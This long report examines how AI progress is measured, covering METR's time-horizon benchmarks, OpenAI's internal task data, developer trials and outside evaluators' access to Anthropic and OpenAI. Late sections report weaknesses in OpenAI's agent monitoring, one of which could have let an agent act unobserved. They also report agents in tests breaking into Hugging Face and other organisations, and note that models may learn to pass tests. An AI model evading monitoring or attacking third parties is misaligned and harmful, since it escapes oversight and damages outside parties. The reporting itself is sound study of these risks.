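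Whether it does help depends on construct validity, which means whether a score measures what people take it to measure. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) points out that measurement science has long required this of any test used as an instrument. For example, a written exam on traffic rules may measure knowledge of the rules precisely but driving ability poorly.

A critic of METR's chart can doubt the level, arguing that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do only much shorter jobs in an office. They can also doubt the rate, arguing that the length of the office jobs that models can do doubles more slowly than the chart suggests.

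Suppose the measured horizon is always *k* times the length of real job that a model can do. Real work then has the same doubling time *D* as the chart, and reaches any given length later by

$$D \times \log_2 k$$

If the measured and real horizons both double every four months, a tenfold gap between them means the real horizon lags by about 13 months. But if the measured horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight, the gap itself doubles every eight months and grows eightfold in two years.

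### Horizons in other fields

METR's tasks are mostly software and research engineering, so its trend may not hold in other fields. In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng examined this in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, using nine existing benchmarks for which they could find model scores and some information about how long the tasks take people.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which is too little to estimate both a horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, Kwa and Cheng assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published percentage. On METR's tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the original ones. They also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, since a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest should score 62.5% when each question has four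 options.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | – |

Performance levels differ enormously between types of task, but most rates of improvement are similar. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at much the same pace. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of its low level. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents work from images of the screen, attributes 75% of the failures examined to them. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking is probably not the whole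 explanation.

Self-driving improved more slowly than the other fields in the comparison, and it is the only one with data from real use instead of a benchmark. This fits the suspicion that benchmarks favour abilities that improve quickly, though data from one company's cars is weak evidence about language models.

#### Where longer does not mean harder

The measure can fail altogether on video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this gentle decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would suggest that a model from 2024 could do nearly 17 hours of work.

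The length of a video is a bad measure of effort because a person can skip through it, and a typical question concerns only a few moments. Kwa and Cheng tested whether irrelevant footage was the problem by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to watch. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant footage doubled in length, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

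Price was also a poor predictor of performance on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on jobs that paid more. This surprised Kwa and Cheng because the jobs resemble METR's tasks.

They therefore excluded a benchmark from their main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. METR's own suite passes this test overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But researchers can't give a new field a time horizon until they have checked that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

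The comparison makes it unlikely that METR's trend is peculiar to its software tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about work that has no benchmark. Kwa and Cheng note that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from these tests. They also expect benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. They could not tell how large this gap was, or whether it stayed constant as models improved.

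### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Witkin bases his argument about realism on METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Besides being scored automatically and involving no other agents, the tasks rarely require careful use of a scarce resource. A single mistake rarely does serious harm, and the environment usually stays as it is until the agent changes it. Someone repairing a company's live payment system would face the opposite conditions in nearly every respect.

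Kwa and colleagues turned these differences into 16 factors and used them to score the "messiness" of every task of a minute or longer. No model then available succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result because the messier tasks are the closest to what software engineers do.

He is right that it is a warning about the level, but the 30% doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would pass only 23% of four-hour tasks, even if they were perfectly tidy. If the messier tasks also tend to be longer, length explains some of the poor results. Measuring the effect of messiness requires comparing messy and tidy tasks that take people equally long. A low score at one date also doesn't show the rate of improvement, and scores on messy tasks could be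 rising as fast as the others. Kwa accepted much of the objection to the level in a later note on the limitations of time horizons.

Witkin's other concern about validity is that METR's tests may partly measure memorization. Of the 35 HCAST task families he confirmed in the original suite, eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public without solutions. Barry's later test, which excluded the public tasks, suggests the effect is usually modest, though Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply.

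#### Passing the tests and being usable

Automatic scoring can also overrate work on realistic tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 METR note on code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. According to the note's title, many of these changes would not be merged, meaning the software's maintainers would not accept them into the main version. For example, a change may pass every test but duplicate existing code, or be too hard to read for the next programmer to modify safely.

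Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a horizon by more than half. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, and maintainers would accept 70% of its passing work at every task length. To produce acceptable work half the time, the model has to pass the tests about 71% of the time, because 0.71 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5. It passes that often only on tasks of about 42 minutes or less, so its 50% horizon falls to about 42 minutes. It has no 80% horizon, because at most 70% of its work would be acceptable at any task length. If maintainers accepted only half of the passing work, it would have no 50% horizon either.

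These examples concern the level of the scores rather than their growth. If maintainers kept accepting 70%, the 42-minute figure would double as fast as the original two-hour figure. Growth would be slower only if maintainers accepted a smaller share as models took on longer tasks, and faster if models learned to write more maintainable code.

### Tests of judgement

METR's update of November 2026 uses tasks that no program can score. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's employees did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

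These seemingly conflicting statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar for competence without being useful enough that METR would want to run it. On that reading, the level is still low but models have improved.

The ratings can't show how fast the models have improved, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no defined size. Lewis makes this objection to capability scales in general.

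In METR's second test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is closer to reviewing research than to producing it. Setting a standard for it is also hard, because competent philosophers disagree about which arguments are good.

Opus 5.5 did much better in the TasteVal experiment, where it matched human experts at choosing and interpreting machine learning experiments. But those problems gave quick feedback, while an evaluation designer may not find out for months whether a test measures anything useful. This suggests that how quickly feedback comes affects the model's performance at least as much as whether the task is called "research", although the two experiments used different tasks and different human standards.

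Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read each evaluation a model designs, whereas an automatic test can run a thousand times overnight. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

### Records from inside OpenAI

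Company records avoid the problem of artificial tasks, because they cover work that somebody actually wanted done. In the report that OpenAI published on 18 November, success rates rose both on tasks of two to four hours and on tasks of four to eight hours, but they varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Work given to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
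| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives broader August-to-October averages of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on the type of task, even within one profession at OpenAI.

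For the same reason, the average success rate can change even if the models don't. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks involving the code for running models. If staff divide their requests equally between the two, the average is 52%. If they later send three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 65.5%. OpenAI's warning about changes in what people delegate is therefore serious, although such a change would need to have affected both length bands to explain the whole increase.

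#### What OpenAI counted as success

OpenAI describes its success rates as estimates. A researcher's request doesn't come with a human completion time or a scoring program, so someone or something has to judge how long the task would have taken a person and whether the agent completed it. Errors in either judgement can change the result.

The amount of help an agent received also matters. TechRadar describes the October figure for tasks of two to four hours, 46%, as the share completed without human intervention. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, also counted tasks completed with human help as successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports, so the November rates are not a simple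 continuation of the September ones.

TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

Agents can be useful even when they often fail to finish tasks unaided. A researcher who starts 16 agents at once can get a lot done even if half of them fail. In a small survey of OpenAI researchers, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In another survey, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 employees said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These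 were hypothetical choices by people who build the product.

The researchers still said they had better judgement than the models. They credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex. This is consistent with METR's finding that models improved at designing evaluations but remained weak at it.

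### Naam's comparison with the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the company data into time horizons and compares them with the benchmark trend. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

Naam estimates the benchmark horizons with the five-point rule of thumb that links the 80% horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The horizons it predicts are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is more than a hundredfold for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about current capabilities and their future growth.

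#### The gap in level

A ratio of 33 implies a predicted 80% horizon of almost nine hours (33 × 16 minutes). METR never measured one that long, and the longest on its chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is a different company's model from earlier in the year, but the lower ratio indicates that the extrapolation accounts for part of the gap.

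METR and OpenAI may also be timing people who know the code to different degrees. METR's times are for someone new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know their systems well, the same task will get a much shorter time. Naam acknowledges this and says that METR put the difference at up to tenfold, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its own code. At those ratios, 16 minutes of work for an insider would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the remaining gap would be between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

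Other differences could widen the gap again. If people helped with some of the tasks that OpenAI counted as successes, unaided agents would have an even shorter horizon. Researchers may also avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which would make the success rates higher than they would be across all of the work.

The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but some gap almost certainly remains. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, as Newsroom America notes. If scores on real work were lower but grew at the same rate, the chart's predictions would only come true later. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap would delay them by 20 months, and a 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold gap by roughly 3 to 11 months.

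#### The gap in rate

Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, which treats tasks of two to four hours as if they all took 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as if they all took 5.7, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. The second length is double the first, so the difference in log-odds of success between the bands gives the slope of METR's formula. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a slope of 0.46.

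| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The same data give a doubling time of five months or a year and a half, depending on which success rate is used. Success rose more on the longer tasks than the old slope predicted, so the curve became flatter and the 80% point hardly moved. The 80% values are less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. The October value equals Naam's adjusted figure partly by coincidence, since this calculation makes no adjustment.

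Ambiguous and impossible requests also affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of the requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this would shorten the 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says its uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

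Naam's point about the rate still has some support. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At that pace, horizons should double about every 3.7 months by the rule of thumb, and grow 3.8-fold between March and October. The estimated 50% horizon grew only 2.6-fold, and the 80% horizon 1.3-fold. However, two dates seven months apart, with an unknown change in the mix of tasks, can't establish a long-run rate. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show a rate.

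The slow growth of the 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, while the 50% horizon matters more to someone who can easily discard failures. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon has grown more slowly than METR's latest trend, but in the same range. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation for Anthropic because it has not published comparable records.

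### Trials with software developers

A company may care more about how much AI speeds up its staff than about how many tasks an agent completes alone. METR studied this in randomised controlled trials. In such a trial on software work, developers may use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks but not on the rest, so a difference in average time should come from the AI rather than the choice of tasks.

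The early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, according to METR's *Progress Report*, even though the best public model of that period had a time horizon of about an hour.

A task that takes a newcomer an hour may take someone who knows the code only 3 to 12 minutes, so an agent that can do it may not save that person any time. Suppose a developer could do a job in 10 minutes, but needs 6 minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails half the time and the developer then does the job by hand, the average time is 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 minutes, a minute longer than working without the agent. With the same failure rate, a 60-minute job that needs 15 minutes of explaining and checking takes an average of 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, which saves a quarter of the time. Small gains in horizon may therefore bring no benefit for a while and then a substantial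 one, as agents begin to manage jobs long enough to be worth handing over.

Follow-up data that METR published in February 2026 suggest that more recent models do speed developers up materially, which is the direction one would expect from rising horizons. But METR now considers the trial method unreliable and could not say precisely how large the effect was.

METR thinks the true acceleration was probably larger than its raw data indicate. One reason is that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving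 on the remaining six is about 8%.

The other reason is that developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If three tasks take an hour each by hand and 90 minutes each with three agents working in parallel, a study that times each task separately finds that AI makes tasks take 50% longer. But the developer finishes all three in 90 minutes instead of three hours, which is twice as fast.

METR has been exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Ordinary work produces these transcripts, so nobody has to give up AI. But they record only work done with an agent, so estimating the time saved requires estimating how long a person would have taken without one.

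## Which models get tested, when and by whom

A trend line includes only models that someone has tested. METR prioritizes tests that inform an assessment of the risks from autonomous AI, but it has also tested models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. On 2 September 2026, the latest entry in its log was the early Claude Mythos Preview, dated 8 May, and the log still lacked some models, such as GPT-5.5. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it would have almost doubled between those dates.

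### Delays and gaps

Models that METR does measure can join the series long after their release. These are some examples from 2025 and early 2026:

| Model | Public release | Added to METR's series | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
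| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |

METR published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without delay because it had tested the model before release (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Google released Gemini 3 Pro a day earlier, but its result appeared 11 weeks later. On New Year's Day, the page listed the November models from OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google's. During those weeks, OpenAI could have looked ahead of Google simply because METR had tested OpenAI's model first.

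A late result does little lasting harm to the trend because METR plots models by release date, so the missing point is eventually added in the right place. A model that METR never tests is a bigger problem. Suppose the best models released in January, May and September have horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours, a doubling every four months. If the testers skip the September leader and measure a cheaper model from the same month with a horizon of 10 hours, a line fitted to the three points gives a doubling time of about six months, which makes progress at the frontier appear slower than it was.

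### Access before and after release

METR needs nobody's permission to test a public model or publish the result, but this testing can't start until the model is released. No company can withdraw an open-weight model, so testers can run it again on a new task suite years later. METR could not rerun several closed models when it changed suites in January 2026.

Testing before release makes the chart more current, but the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had limited time in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. The result appeared in May, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By then the tested version was about two months old, and Anthropic had since improved the model.

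Some models are never released to the public, and METR can learn about those only from inside the company. In November 2025, METR announced that it would start assessing whole companies instead of single models, and it ran a pilot the following spring. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Because the pilot covered all four developers over the same month, it allows a fairer comparison between companies than a test at one of them. But it assessed the risk from agents inside the companies, and a single month can't show how fast their models were improving.

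### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from the company's own use of AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

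Anthropic gave METR its test scores for internal models, along with records of training compute, headcount, spending on agents and the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw staff surveys and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. METR, as quoted by Zvi, believes the two employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. This must have helped METR understand unfamiliar records, but it also gave Anthropic a part in interpreting them.

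The records covered three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. A fourth unreleased model dated from 2022. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to these models. METR relied on Anthropic's scores and, since the models had no release date, dated each one by the day most employees could start using it. These data points are therefore a different kind of evidence from METR's own time horizons, for which METR runs every test itself.

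#### How solid is the factor of two?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, but not all of it. The number rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and different ways of analysing those scores give quite different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
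|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval is narrower than it should be because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. However, Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version of the analysis gave a result of around two, including versions that changed the benchmarks or left out some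 models.

METR offers two explanations for why its estimate of the acceleration is lower, at 1.4, when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Slower early progress by Anthropic could produce such a gap. For example, if Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and the industry's by 13.5, a current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.4 times the industry's. In that case, some of the acceleration would be Anthropic catching up.

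The philosopher Toby Ord reaches the same figure of 1.4 in another way. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a jump in ability that does not repeat every year. If 5 of the 19 points in the invented example came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the factor of two more seriously. They may well be right, but their account can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. A check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli is more useful to outsiders because he used public data to examine the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's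 result but came away convinced.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. On the simplest reading, this means AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old rate, AI adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18, so without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, AI's contribution falls to 0.32.

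METR did not measure the 80%. It reached it by judging how well each possible cause explained the evidence:

- Training compute: Anthropic is using more of it, but METR is confident that a faster increase in compute does not explain the acceleration.
- Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough: METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes that they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted so long.
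- AI: the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Researchers told METR that they now try many ideas they would once have skipped, because each took a day or two to implement.

The timing fits, but many things change at a fast-growing company in any month. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

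In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees put their own productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with emoji reactions, and a person's speed is a poor guide to the company's. If a 100-day project consists of 50 days of work that AI speeds up twelvefold and 50 days of waiting for training runs that it doesn't speed up, the project still takes about 54 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast. A doubling of the company's speed would therefore be consistent with a real twelvefold gain for individuals, but also with a much smaller gain that employees exaggerate.

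#### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed parts of it, including the detailed description of METR's data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. The published report has a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but METR concedes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

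METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or research ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Another team with the same records might have reached a different conclusion, and readers cannot tell how different it would have been.

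Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster too and worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker one for hiding the evidence from everyone, since a second outside group could examine the full report in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR.

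### What a chart of public models can miss

The assessment shows how a series of public models can misrepresent the pace of progress. If a company's internal models are always three months ahead of its public ones, a chart of the public models shows the right pace, three months late. But if the lead grows from three months to six over a year, the public models advance by only nine months' worth of internal progress in that year, and the pace looks a quarter slower than it is.

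Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, at least three months later. But the newest models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, well within the margin of error, so at least some of the acceleration was already visible in the public record.

Access also showed that Anthropic knew more than it published. Its public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators. The public wording was true but not very informative, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in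 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

Access to only one company's internal models skews comparisons between companies. If a chart included Anthropic's internal models but only the public models of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic would appear to be months ahead even if all three were level. Internal results are best used to study one developer's pace, unless evaluators collect them from several developers at once, as METR did in its pilot in the spring.

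### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but some of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, give it free access and tokens. In the August experiment by Li and colleagues, an average run of Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90. At that price, the roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation would cost about $90,000, though METR's actual costs are probably much lower because most of its tasks are shorter. Still, a small nonprofit that tests many models would notice the expense if the free tokens stopped. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used its free tokens mostly to analyse data.

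METR probably depends more on access than on tokens. It can buy tokens for public models but not access to internal records, and a company that disliked a report could decline to cooperate on the next one. An evaluator might therefore soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

METR's published work gives some evidence against this. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the small sample and wording of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later for the 11-week assessment. One such case can't rule out subtler pressure. The November finding is also an imperfect test of independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and some investors will like the news that its models are improving twice as fast, even if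 it may alarm regulators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR and Redwood Research had already tried this at OpenAI in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and worked on a device that never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One weakness could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unobserved. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators have not verified this.

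Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what its risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, run narrow tests and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only member of the top tier.

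Before October, most of METR's work for these companies came with much tighter conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. The terms of recent projects compare as follows:

| Project | What the evaluators saw | The company's control over publication |
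|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | The model and its unedited reasoning | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report |
| Pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad summary of a 61-page report could appear, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
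| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, August to October | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact only certain categories, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

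The last row is a clear improvement on paper, but its value depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. For example, evidence about what makes training more efficient might count as architecture. The November report does not show how Anthropic will interpret them, since McCandlish says that the work behind it began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. A stronger test would be a report by the team inside Anthropic that the company would rather not see published.

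Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't ask to leave, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Companies' main worry is that evaluators could take secrets to a rival.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors can do much yet, however good their access. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor normally checks a clear claim against an accepted standard, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Even good results on tests of a model's behaviour may only show that it learned in training to do well on them. Cotra concludes that the evidence has to be public, so that many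 researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. METR's own report, published six weeks later, did not meet this requirement, as METR acknowledges. Access without publication can still uncover dangerous flaws, as it did in the pilot at OpenAI, but it does less to help other researchers improve the measurements.

### When testing itself is unsafe

Capable agents can also do damage during a test. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

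Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations. As Cotra notes, both companies also reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. A halt leaves a gap in one developer's test results while its competitors' models continue to appear. A slowdown in training delays new models, so the trend may flatten because companies chose to wait, and a reader who saw only the chart could not tell whether progress had become harder.

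METR searched its own evaluations for similar cases, and at the end of August METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also disclosed two attacks by outsiders on its systems. In March, someone stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the May attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A stolen key to an unreleased model would be far more serious, so companies have reason to demand better security from evaluators before sharing more with them.

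Safer testing can make new results harder to compare with old ones. Suppose a task requires the agent to download software, and the testers cut off internet access after an incident. A model that would have passed before the change now fails, although its ability is the same. The testers can put a copy of the software inside the test environment, but this makes the task slightly easier because the agent no longer has to find the right version. They would need to run some older models under the new conditions to find out how much the change affects results.

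## Using a trend to decide when safeguards are due

Safeguards can take months to build, so a company has to start on them before it has a model that needs them. Leading developers have therefore published capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which they require stronger safeguards. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that no others were necessary.

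The thresholds most closely related to agency are those for AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's 2023 framework on the danger that a model that improves itself, and so gets better at making further improvements, could advance too fast for people to react. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast.

### Thresholds for AI research at three companies

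| Framework | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for automating research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as in force in November 2026 | Two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
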